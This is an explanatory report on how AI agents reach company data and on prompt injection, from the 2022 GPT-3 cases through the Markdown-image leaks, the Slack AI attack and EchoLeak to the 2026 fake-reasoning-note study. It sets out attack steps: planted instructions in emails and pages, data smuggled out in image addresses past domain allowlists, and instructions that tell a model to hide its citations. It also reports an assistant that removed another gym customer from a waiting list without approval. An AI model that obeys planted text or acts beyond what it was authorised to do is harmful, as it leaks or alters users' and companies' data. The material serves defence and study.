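# AI agents and company data: leaks, deletions, missing records and prompt injection

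## How an AI agent reads, moves and changes company data

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and running tools such as search, email or database commands until it finishes a task. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, shared files and customer records so that agents can answer enquiries or update accounts with little supervision. The same connections let an agent leak, delete or change data, sometimes because an outsider tricked it and sometimes because it carried out a legitimate task badly. Afterwards, the company often cannot tell what the agent read or did.

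AI agents are harder to predict than older automation. *Building effective agents*, a guide that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows. Programmers fix the sequence of steps in a workflow in code and the model carries out some of them, whereas an agent's model chooses the steps as it goes. Companies want agents for this flexibility, but it also means nobody can list beforehand every record an agent will open.

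### One run of a sales agent

Larkfield Pumps, an invented company with 200 employees, sells industrial pumps. Its AI sales agent reads enquiries in a shared inbox, searches the customer database and drafts replies, which a salesperson checks and sends. One morning Dana Ortiz of Hadley Water, a utility that is also invented, asks the price of forty replacement pumps.

A language model and an ordinary program, often called the harness, handle her email. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness assembles the model's input, runs the tools and holds the credentials. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and a sales agent can follow the same pattern.

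When the email arrives, the run starts and the harness builds a prompt. Each message in a Codex prompt has a role that sets its weight. System messages count most, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Larkfield's instructions might tell the model to quote list prices and promise no delivery dates. The prompt also lists the tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. It ends with the request to draft a reply to the new enquiry.

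The harness sends all of this to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run one of the tools. Here the model first requests the text of the email, then a search of the customer database for "Hadley Water". The harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The result contains an address, past orders, a negotiated discount and free-text notes that salespeople have typed in over the years. The next call retrieves a price list from the shared drive, and another saves a draft. The run ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

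The context is all the text available to the model at one moment. By the end of this run, it holds Larkfield's instructions, a stranger's email, a customer's file and a price list. In principle, these deserve different degrees of trust. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) ranks the developer as most trusted, followed by the company operating the agent, the user, and then whatever comes in from the environment. But Chu notes that tool results typically go back into the context with no explicit mark of how far to trust them. Prompt injection, in which planted text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, exploits this lack of marking.

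Longer runs make record-keeping harder. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, but a model can process only a limited amount of text. When the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted and unreadable to the user. Anyone who later wants to know exactly what text the model was given will need a copy saved at the time.

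### Connectors

A connector lets an agent reach an outside service or data store. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in late 2024, so Larkfield's programmers did not have to write a separate link to every service. The official MCP documentation describes three components. The host is the application that runs the agent and enforces the company's security policies. A server sits in front of each outside service and offers tools to run and resources to read. The host creates clients, each of which connects it to exactly one server.

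At Larkfield, the host has one client for email, one for customer records and one for the shared drive. The protocol's designers wanted servers to receive only the information they need, so the full conversation stays with the host. That protects Ortiz's email from another, badly run server. It also means the customer-records server can log a search for Hadley Water without having received the email that prompted it.

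Codex limits which files and network connections its own command-line tool can use, but Bolin says that tools from MCP servers are not subject to those limits and must enforce their own.

### How the agent gets its access

Each service checks a credential before it releases any data. The type of credential determines how much the agent can access and whose name appears in the records.

Suppose Priya, a Larkfield salesperson, signs in and lets the agent act for her. Microsoft calls this a delegated permission, and it lets an application reach only what the signed-in user can. The limit is real but loose, because Priya can probably open thousands of files she has never looked at, and the agent can search them all.

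An agent that starts by itself when an email arrives has no signed-in user. It usually runs under a service account, an account that belongs to software, and holds what Microsoft calls application permissions. According to Microsoft, the application permission Mail.Read lets a program read every mailbox in the organisation by default. Larkfield's agent needs only one inbox but gets access to all of the company's inboxes. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, wrote in June 2026 that application permissions are "resource-wide" by design.

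Administrators can narrow a program's access. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes how to limit a program to chosen mailboxes. These narrower grants are independent of the broad ones, however, so the program keeps its broad access unless the administrator also removes the broad grant.

An OAuth token can carry either kind of permission. OAuth is a standard under which a service issues a program with a token, a string of characters that represents a set of permissions, so that the program doesn't have to handle anyone's password. MCP uses OAuth as the main way to authorise agents, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A well-made token covers one narrow job and expires soon. Many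 tokens last far longer, and anyone who gets hold of an ordinary token can use it.

An API key is even cruder. It is a fixed string that a program presents to a service, and NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* points out that it does not prove who is presenting it. Such keys give broad access, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. If Larkfield's invoicing script and marketing tool share the sales agent's key to the customer database, the database cannot distinguish the three. NIST also found people giving agents their own passwords or running agents on a laptop under their own account, so the agent can be mistaken for the employee.

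Vendors have begun to offer better ways to identify AI agents. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, each agent has its own identity, which can appear as the subject of its tokens. An agent can also send email that Microsoft lists as coming from the agent's own mailbox. Microsoft now advises against using traditional service accounts for AI agents, which it designed for programs that do the same thing every time.

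Access is usually broad largely because developers are in a hurry. Adithyan RK (2026) observed in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* that developers hand out powerful keys and service accounts because that is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, and the same permissions then go into production. Larkfield's key to the customer database allows reading, writing and deleting, although the job requires only reading records and occasionally adding a note.

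Oversight at the design stage is often poor too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives as examples a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also describes a hypothetical company that reviewed its procurement agent's permissions only once, on the day the agent went live.

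Haste and neglect can be fixed, but an agent's freedom to choose its own steps is a harder problem. Security staff have long followed the rule of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access needed for the task. Booth and colleagues ask the public how anyone can apply that rule to an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable" at deployment, but they don't offer an answer. The Australian Signals Directorate advises using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, that advice rules out Larkfield's sales agent and probably most products sold for the same job.

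### Four kinds of harm

Internal exposure occurs when employees see data they have no right to see. A trainee at Larkfield asks the agent for background on Hadley Water, and the answer includes credit notes that only the finance department should read. The agent's account had access to the notes, although the trainee's did not. Booth and colleagues raise a subtler case, in which an agent combines data from several places into one answer. Somebody then has to decide how sensitive the combination is and whether the person asking may have it.

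Exfiltration means moving data out of an organisation to someone who should not have it. The agent might quote Hadley Water's private discount in a draft to a new enquirer, and Priya, in a hurry, might send it. An attacker may also cause such a leak deliberately. Either way, the company cannot reliably get the information back.

The agent might delete the wrong Hadley Water record when told to tidy up duplicate entries. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a more serious hypothetical, in which an agent that installs software updates has permission to write almost anywhere on company machines. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting part of the evidence along with the logs.

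Alteration changes a record's contents but leaves the record in place. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had tampered with an Australian gym's booking system. While trying to get its user into a class, the assistant booked beyond the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate cited the case as an example of an agent reaching its goal in an unintended way. At Larkfield, an agent might change a discount, which could go unnoticed for longer than a missing record because a wrong figure in a database looks much like a right one.

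### Five questions about any action

Visibility is an organisation's ability to answer five questions about something an agent did:

1. Which agent acted?
2. On whose authority?
3. What did it read?
4. What did it send or change?
5. Which text caused it to act?

Companies track what agents do with tools that they mostly bought before they had agents, and all of these tools can miss some of that activity. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects files and messages for sensitive content and blocks or reports their movement. An audit log records who did what in a service and when. A network monitor records which addresses machines contact and how much data passes between them. An endpoint monitor runs on a laptop or server and records the programs that start there, the files they open and the connections they make.

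Suppose Hadley Water complains in March that a rival knows its discount. Larkfield opens the customer database's audit log and finds several hundred searches that week under a key that three programs share, so the log does not show which program ran each one. BRG's *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026), a short notice from a consulting firm, attributes this kind of confusion to shared keys and to agent features that vendors switch on by default.

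It is also unclear who authorized the run. An incoming email started it, and the closest person to being responsible is the administrator who approved the service account a year ago. The database may have logged the agent's search terms but not the records it returned, so the log may not show what the agent read. The mail server correctly shows that Priya sent the message, but not that the agent wrote it.

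The cause is the hardest to recover. The model may have misread a note in Hadley Water's file, or the rival's enquiry may have contained a planted instruction. The evidence was in the context, which the harness assembled and may since have discarded. RK reports that many teams do not log an agent's intermediate decisions in enough detail to reconstruct an incident. Running the agent again may not help, since apparently identical prompts can lead to different actions, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns. Saving everything makes the logs very large, and much of what they contain is repetitive. If an attacker did misuse the agent, the log entries can still look legitimate because a trusted account carried out each step.

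NIST is working on much the same questions. Booth and colleagues propose to study how to tell agents from people, how to authorise them, how to link each agent to the user it acts for, how to log its actions, and how to track where its prompts and data came from. Ordinary login and permission systems do least to address the last of these, which bears on the fifth question. In November 2026 the project was still at the consultation stage. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, had summarised the comments received so far on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was inviting more.

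## 2022 to 2024: How text in a document can become a command

In 2022, before companies had agents to worry about, security researchers began asking which text had caused a model to act. On 11 September that year Riley Goodside, an early experimenter with prompts, posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a passage from English to French. The passage was an order to drop the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not obey them, but this made no difference.

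The next day, the software developer Simon Willison argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) that this was a security hole and proposed calling it prompt injection. Companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed and sending the combined text to GPT-3. Within days a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that worked this way, and strangers got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten the president.

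Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) shows that the company had already reported the fault privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, so OpenAI had known of it all summer. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits Jon Cefalu with that report. Willison later found that a Twitter user had written "prompt-injection attack" on 13 May, four months before he did.

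The first proposed fixes soon failed. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, but another programmer soon got an instruction past it. Others proposed using a second AI prompt to check for injections, but the planted text could include a message for the checker too. By 16 September, Willison, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), doubted that any such rule could be complete. A defence that works 99% of the time is poor security because attackers keep trying until they find the remaining 1%. Each new version of a model might also respond differently to the same prompt, so developers would have to repeat their tests.

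### Attackers who never speak to the model

In these early cases the attacker was the user. This is now called direct prompt injection. A user who tricks a translation tool can embarrass its owner, but can't easily reach another customer's data.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described a way around that limit. Models were starting to read web pages, documents and emails on their users' behalf, so an attacker could leave instructions in one of these and wait for somebody else's model to retrieve them. The paper called this indirect prompt injection. Larkfield's sales agent is exposed to it every time it opens an enquiry from a stranger.

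To test the idea, the researchers built mock assistants on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for searching the web, handling email, reading an address book and keeping notes. The tools returned prepared content, so the tests touched no real accounts. In one test, the assistant read an email containing planted instructions, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded them the message, which could then take over any assistant that read it. In another, the assistant saved part of the planted text in its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation. It then followed the planted instructions again.

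They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page a user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions in an invisible part of the page were enough to redirect it. One planted text gave Bing Chat the goal of finding out the user's real name without arousing suspicion, but did not script the conversation. After a question about the weather, Bing Chat began to chat about the user's work, got a name, and then pressed the user to follow a link with the name encoded in it. Bing Chat ended a session if a user typed a known trick for evading its rules, but did not block the same trick when it came from a web page.

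Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, and they planted their text only in local files, so the study shows that the attack was possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work. An attack on a code-completion tool worked much less well inside larger programs. However, most of the planted instructions worked as first drafted, even with spelling mistakes, and the attack took no special skill.

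### One stream of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt that Larkfield's harness builds reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. The model calculates a likely next token from the whole sequence, adds it to the end, and repeats. The markers that show each message's role are also tokens, and the model follows them only because it was trained to. No separate mechanism stops it from following a sentence in the customer file as an instruction.

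Databases once had a similar-looking fault. Suppose Larkfield's website has a search box for part numbers, and a program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command written in SQL, the standard database language. A visitor can type characters that end the part number early, then add a command to delete the table. The database receives one string and carries out both commands. This is called SQL injection, and the parameterised query is a proper fix. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database can treat that text only as a value to look up.

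In his first post, Willison hoped for the same solution, with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader told him that one of OpenAI's models already had both inputs, and that injection through the data input still worked. In April 2023 he added a note that separating the two looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the models available then.

Many security staff still expect the fix for SQL injection to work for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the comparison dangerous for that reason. Engineers can make a database keep commands separate from values. Inside a model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'", so training a model to favour instructions, or marking text as data, tries to add a distinction that the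 underlying technology doesn't have. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers a different comparison, with a "confused deputy", a program that somebody tricks into misusing its own authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

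Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The engineers let the compiler write files in a system directory so it could record usage statistics there, but that directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a customer named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing information was lost.

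Hardy found it hard to say who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until somebody widened the compiler's permissions. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked legitimate requests. He traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to specify which it was using for a particular write.

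His solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the debugging output. A customer who has no access to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler.

Larkfield's agent is in the same position as the compiler. A stranger can't open Hadley Water's file, but the agent can, and it accepts text from strangers. Hardy's solution doesn't fully solve the problem for agents. Tymshare's programmers had decided in advance what each write was for, and the compiler only needed a way to express it. An agent infers the purpose of each tool call from its context, which includes the stranger's text, so even with a separate capability for every file it could still pick the wrong one. For this reason, David C calls language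 models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises companies to limit what a deceived model can do, and to consider not using one if they can't accept the remaining risk.

### How models infer who is speaking

None of this explains why role markers fail so badly despite so much training. A model might recognize that an order came from a web page and obey it anyway, or it might not properly recognize the source. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue for the second explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They propose that a model infers who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, and less from the markers.

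Their main test exploits the working notes that reasoning models write before they answer. The notes have their own marker and strongly influence what the model writes next. The researchers had another model write fake notes in the target's style, concluding that a forbidden request was allowed, and put them where a user's message or a web page would go. A model that tracked the source of the text would have treated the fake notes as an outsider's argument.

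They first tried 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. Plain requests and standard tricks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the fake notes attached, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied in more than 80% of cases, and the GPT-5 models in 17% to 52%.

Their second test was closer to what an agent faces in a company. An agent with command-line access had to summarise a web page while its workspace contained a file of secrets. The researchers took 100 Wikipedia pages and hid an order to upload the file in each one. With the order alone, gpt-oss-20b tried to upload the file in 26% of runs, and the other models tried in 0% to 2%. When the researchers added fake notes to the order, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%. In the example run they published, the user had explicitly warned the agent about malicious commands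 in the page.

The notes' success depended much more on their style than on their content. Notes that permitted a request for an irrelevant reason, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for notes that gave plausible reasons. When the researchers had the notes reworded to make the same argument without sounding like the model, success fell from 61% to 10%. If the notes had worked by persuasion, one would expect content to matter more than style.

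Ye and colleagues also studied the models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from that activity. Because the wording never changed, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the markers attributed everything to the user. Across four models and 200 real conversations, text that users had typed still scored 76% to 88% as user text after the researchers relabelled it as tool output.

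The last experiment linked these scores to the success of ordinary injections. The researchers kept one upload command fixed and varied the text around it with 212 templates, some of which only added a claim that the command came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group where it scored as least user-like and 70% of the time in the group where it scored as most user-like.

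That is a correlation, and a template might also sway a model in some way that the classifier doesn't capture. But higher scores predicted success even among templates that claimed the same role, which makes the explanation more credible. The internal measurements cover only models of up to about 120 billion parameters, and the six models in the main tests all date from 2025. Fake notes also worked on three models from other companies, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2, in 74% to 92% of cases. Ye and colleagues expect developers to train models to recognise this trick, as they have with older ones, and expect attackers to find others. Researchers began studying in earnest in October 2025 how well such training and filters work against attackers who adapt.

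### How data left through images and links

A hijacked agent with an email tool can send data to the attacker. Most chatbots in 2023 had no such tool but still leaked data because of how they displayed their answers.

Chatbots commonly format answers in Markdown, which represents a picture as a web address with a few symbols around it. When the answer arrives, the user's browser automatically fetches the picture from that address. A web address can have extra text on the end, which the server receives with the request. The planted instructions therefore tell the model to include a picture from the attacker's server and to add a summary of the conversation to its address. The browser sends that summary to the attacker when it requests the picture.

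Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated this on his blog, Embrace The Red. His post *Bing Chat* describes how a comment or an advertisement on a web page could make Bing Chat leak secrets from elsewhere on the same page. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) later listed eleven products in which he had found and reported the fault, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat.

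Microsoft learned of the flaw in Bing Chat on 8 April 2023 and had fixed it by 15 June. The fix appears to have relied on a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load pictures. Anthropic took two weeks in July to fix the flaw in Claude. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Claude then loaded pictures only after the user clicked a button.

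Google Bard already had a list of permitted domains when it gained access to users' documents and email that autumn. The list included Google's own domains, but anyone can write a small program in Google Apps Script and run it at a Google address. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger used one to copy whatever arrived in the picture address into a document of his own. He reported the problem on 19 September, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. The list of domains had not changed, so he assumed that Google was now filtering what went into the addresses.

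OpenAI was the slowest to act. It received a report on 9 April 2023 and, according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*, marked it "won't fix". In December it introduced a check on each image address before ChatGPT displayed the image. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, found this a bit odd, since OpenAI could have blocked outside domains altogether. Data could still leak despite the check. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that Rehberger made a separate image address for each of 36 letters and digits, and nine passed, enough to spell out short words one request at a time.

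The check also ran only in the web version of ChatGPT. In 2024 OpenAI released a Mac app without it, and by then ChatGPT also had a long-term memory. Rehberger exploited both the missing check and the memory. A malicious web page or document planted an instruction in the memory, and from then on the app sent him every conversation. Greshake and colleagues had shown much the same weakness with their mock assistant's notes, but ChatGPT had millions of users.

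Ordinary links can carry data in the same way, but usually somebody has to click them. Slack, Discord and similar services remove the need for a click because they fetch a preview of any link that appears in a chat. Willison noted in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (2024) that the request for the preview would deliver whatever the address contained.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI

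The early chatbots mostly put a conversation or a web page at risk, but Microsoft 365 Copilot could search a company's email and documents. On 17 January 2024 Rehberger told Microsoft that Copilot could write characters that its users couldn't see. Microsoft closed the report a day later as low severity. On 10 February he reported a complete attack that used those characters to steal sales figures.

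Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack that begins when the attacker sends an email or shares a document containing instructions. When the victim asks Copilot about it, Copilot follows the instructions, searches for other messages and writes what it finds into a link in invisible characters, so the link looks harmless. If the victim clicks the link, the attacker's server receives the data. In March Rehberger showed that the attack could also steal login codes.

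The search is the worrying part because Copilot used the victim's own access to fetch valuable material. The attacker's message didn't need to contain that material or appear alongside it. Hardy's "The Confused Deputy" describes a similar problem, in which a program is tricked into misusing its authority.

By July the attack no longer worked. Microsoft did not respond when Rehberger asked how it had fixed the fault. He noticed that Copilot had stopped displaying links, but he could still inject instructions. A year later EchoLeak, another attack on Copilot, worked without the user having to click a link.

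Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's Slack messages, had a related fault. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker with an ordinary account in the company's Slack. The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there. A developer has saved a key to a service in a private channel that the attacker can't read. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, it searches both channels and puts the key and the attacker's instruction in its context. Following the instruction, it replies with a false error message and a link to log in again, with the key hidden in the link's address.

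Slack AI cites the messages behind its answers, but in this test it cited only the developer's private channel and not the attacker's post. The post was also missing from the first page of search results, so the developer would have had little chance of finding out which text had caused the answer. In a second test, with a link to a fake login page, Slack AI did cite the attacker's post, so investigators can't rely on the citations to consistently show where an answer came from.

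PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, reported the fault to Slack on 14 August 2024. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, and that any member could search public channels by design. This was true but did not address the fault, which was in what Slack AI did with a public message after finding it. PromptArmor published on 20 August and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that the attack required "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The circumstances were limited in that the attacker needed an account. But Slack AI had begun reading uploaded files on 14 August, and PromptArmor thought an outsider could probably now insert an instruction through a PDF, though it had not tested this.

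### What vendors counted as a fix

Few of these companies explained their reasoning, so it has to be inferred from what they changed. They mostly blocked the method a researcher had just used to get data out. Amazon stopped its business assistant from displaying links. The makers of a ChatGPT plugin that could send email added a confirmation step after Rehberger used the plugin to steal a user's message. OpenAI removed another plugin, which a web page could use to make private code repositories public. For injections that only produced false or misleading answers, Rehberger found that vendors had settled on a notice that AI makes mistakes.

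These repairs were improvements, because an attacker who can't get the data out gains much less, and a list of permitted domains is a firm rule, unlike a model's training. But each repair blocked only one way for data to leave one product and did not prevent the injection itself. Greshake and colleagues had already explained why filtering the incoming text was unattractive. A filter too simple to follow instructions might miss disguised ones, and a filter capable of decoding them might also follow them.

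Lists of permitted domains have also kept failing the way Bard's did. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman in which one untrusted email made it leak the contents of dozens of others, including medical and legal ones. Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, where a Google Form will store any text included in its URL.

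## June 2025: One email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot leak

Six months after Rehberger noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot had stopped displaying links, researchers at Aim Labs, the research department of the security firm Aim Security, found another way to get a company's data out of it. They named the attack EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account of the attack. A zero-click attack succeeds without the victim opening or clicking anything the attacker sent. In this one, the attacker sent an employee one email, from any address, and the employee only had to keep using Copilot as usual.

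### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Only employees could question Copilot, so an outsider could not give it instructions directly. But Copilot drew its answers from the employee's mailbox as well as from company files and Teams chats, and anyone can send an email to a mailbox. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on published material, assumes that the company also had ordinary spam and malware filters. Such filters are designed to catch emails that carry something harmful, such as an infected attachment, but this email contained only text.

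The email then had to reach the model. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the company's material for relevant passages and adds them to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Aim's researchers didn't know exactly how the search worked, but they assumed that it represented each passage as a list of numbers and chose passages whose numbers were close to the question's. A short email would then match only a narrow range of questions, so they wrote a very long one for the system to split into pieces. They gave each piece a heading on a different office subject, such as onboarding or leave, above the same instructions. Copilot retrieved the email when they asked about various topics, though Ravia doesn't report how often. Microsoft appears to have assumed that anything relevant in an employee's mailbox was fit to use in an answer, whoever had sent it.

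Microsoft's main defence against prompt injection was a classifier it calls XPIA, for cross-prompt injection attack, which was meant to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. That works only if planted instructions look different from ordinary mail. Aim worded its email as a request to the human recipient and didn't mention Copilot or AI. Office workers often get emails asking them to find information and pass it on. Ravia blames the classifier's failure on a shortage of realistic training examples, but better examples might not help much when the same sentence can be a legitimate request from a manager or an attack from a stranger.

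Once the email was in the context, the model followed its instructions to pick out the most sensitive information available and attach it to a web address. Copilot also deleted links to outside sites from its answers before the employee could click them, but Markdown has more than one format for a link, and Microsoft's filter caught only the common one. Aim used a format that puts the address on a separate line, so the link stayed in the answer. At this point the attack still needed the employee to click the link.

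As in the 2023 attacks, using an image meant that the user didn't have to click. The filter also missed images written in the alternative format. Copilot's content security policy stopped Aim for a while. Most of the domains it permitted were Microsoft's own, and the list was a good defence only if data sent to those domains stayed there.

The researchers found a SharePoint address that would pass a request on to an outside server, but only if the victim had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams address that fetched any page named in the request and needed no invitation. They put their own server's address, with the data attached, inside the Teams address. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the researchers' server. Data had left Bard in much the same way, through a domain that Google permitted.

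Copilot normally cites the messages behind an answer, which might have exposed the attack. The attacker therefore included an instruction in the email telling its "recipient" never to refer to it, and Copilot left the email out of its citations. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. An employee who became suspicious would have had no citation leading back to the email.

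Ravia says the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat so far, the passages retrieved for the employee's questions, and details such as the company's name. The attack took whatever the employee's own questions had brought into that context, which is a serious leak because people ask Copilot about the things they are working on. Reddy and Gujral describe the email as making Copilot open internal files, but Aim's account doesn't support that.

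### Two severity scores and no known victims

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft made initial repairs in April and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia believes that no setting a customer's administrators could change would have prevented the attack before the fix.

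GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores out of ten. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 (critical), while NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, gave it 7.5 (high). Both agreed that the attack was easy, worked over a network, needed no account or user action, and badly compromised confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that the damage spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could alter data to a limited extent, but NIST accepted neither point. Whether the damage spread depends on whether Copilot and the mailboxes it reads count as one system or two. If they are two, the flaw in Copilot gave an outsider access to another system, and Microsoft was right to give the higher score.

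EchoLeak is not known to have been used against any customer. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed this, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation three days after publication. Microsoft's confirmation is the best evidence available because it runs the service and holds the records, but Ravia doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. The attack was demonstrated on a live commercial product rather than a mock assistant.

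The fix resembled the earlier ones. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot began stripping the overlooked link format and embedded images from outside content. Other attacks made Copilot leak again in 2026. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported the one-click SearchLeak attack in June, and *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three zero-click attacks in December.

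### The lethal trifecta

Five days after Aim's publication, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data from an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have supplied
- a way to send information out

He listed fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. Vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. His list is useful because a company can check an agent against it before deployment, without predicting what an attacker will write.

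EchoLeak had all three elements, and removing any one of them would have stopped the theft. Without access to files, mail and chats, Copilot would have had little to leak except what the employee had typed, but it would also have been useless for questions about the company's work. Without outside email, the planted text would never have reached the model. Reddy and Gujral note that the attack fails if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. That would limit Copilot less, although an employee who saved a stranger's document to a shared folder could still expose it to planted text.

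Without a way to send data outside the company, the model might still have followed the email's instructions, but the data would have appeared only on the screen of an employee who was already entitled to see it. The answer could still have been false or misleading. Microsoft had tried to block data from leaving with its link filter and its list of domains, but one gap in each was enough to let it out.

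Larkfield's sales agent reads strangers' emails and searches customer records, but a salesperson, Priya, sends its replies. Whether customer data can leak through those replies depends largely on how carefully she reads each draft. If a draft contains a picture and her mail program loads it, that could send out Hadley Water's discount before she reads anything. Limiting drafts to plain text would prevent leaks through pictures, but the discount could still be written into an ordinary sentence.

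Larkfield could instead take away the private data and give the agent only the public price list. The agent could then quote for forty pumps, but Priya would have to look up Hadley Water's discount. That seems a good trade-off for first enquiries from strangers. Untrusted content is the hardest element to remove because the agent's job is to answer strangers. Staff could copy a part number and a quantity into fixed fields and show the agent only those, but they would then be doing much of its work. Larkfield would also have to deal with the free-text notes in the customer file, since salespeople may have pasted customers' messages into them.

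An agent that passes Willison's test can still do damage. Larkfield's agent has a key to the customer database that lets it delete and change records, and a stranger's email could make it do so even if it had no way to send data out. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a classification of AI agents, reports a broader version of the trifecta from Microsoft's security analysis of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own device. In that version, the third element includes acting on outside services as well as communicating with them.

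### Connectors that users put together

Microsoft could fix Copilot for every customer at once because it controlled the whole product. Nobody has that control when users choose their own connectors. Willison worries that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. One tool might hold private data and another might provide a way to send it out, and neither vendor can know what else the user has installed. Two demonstrations in 2025 showed that a single connector can also supply everything an attacker needs.

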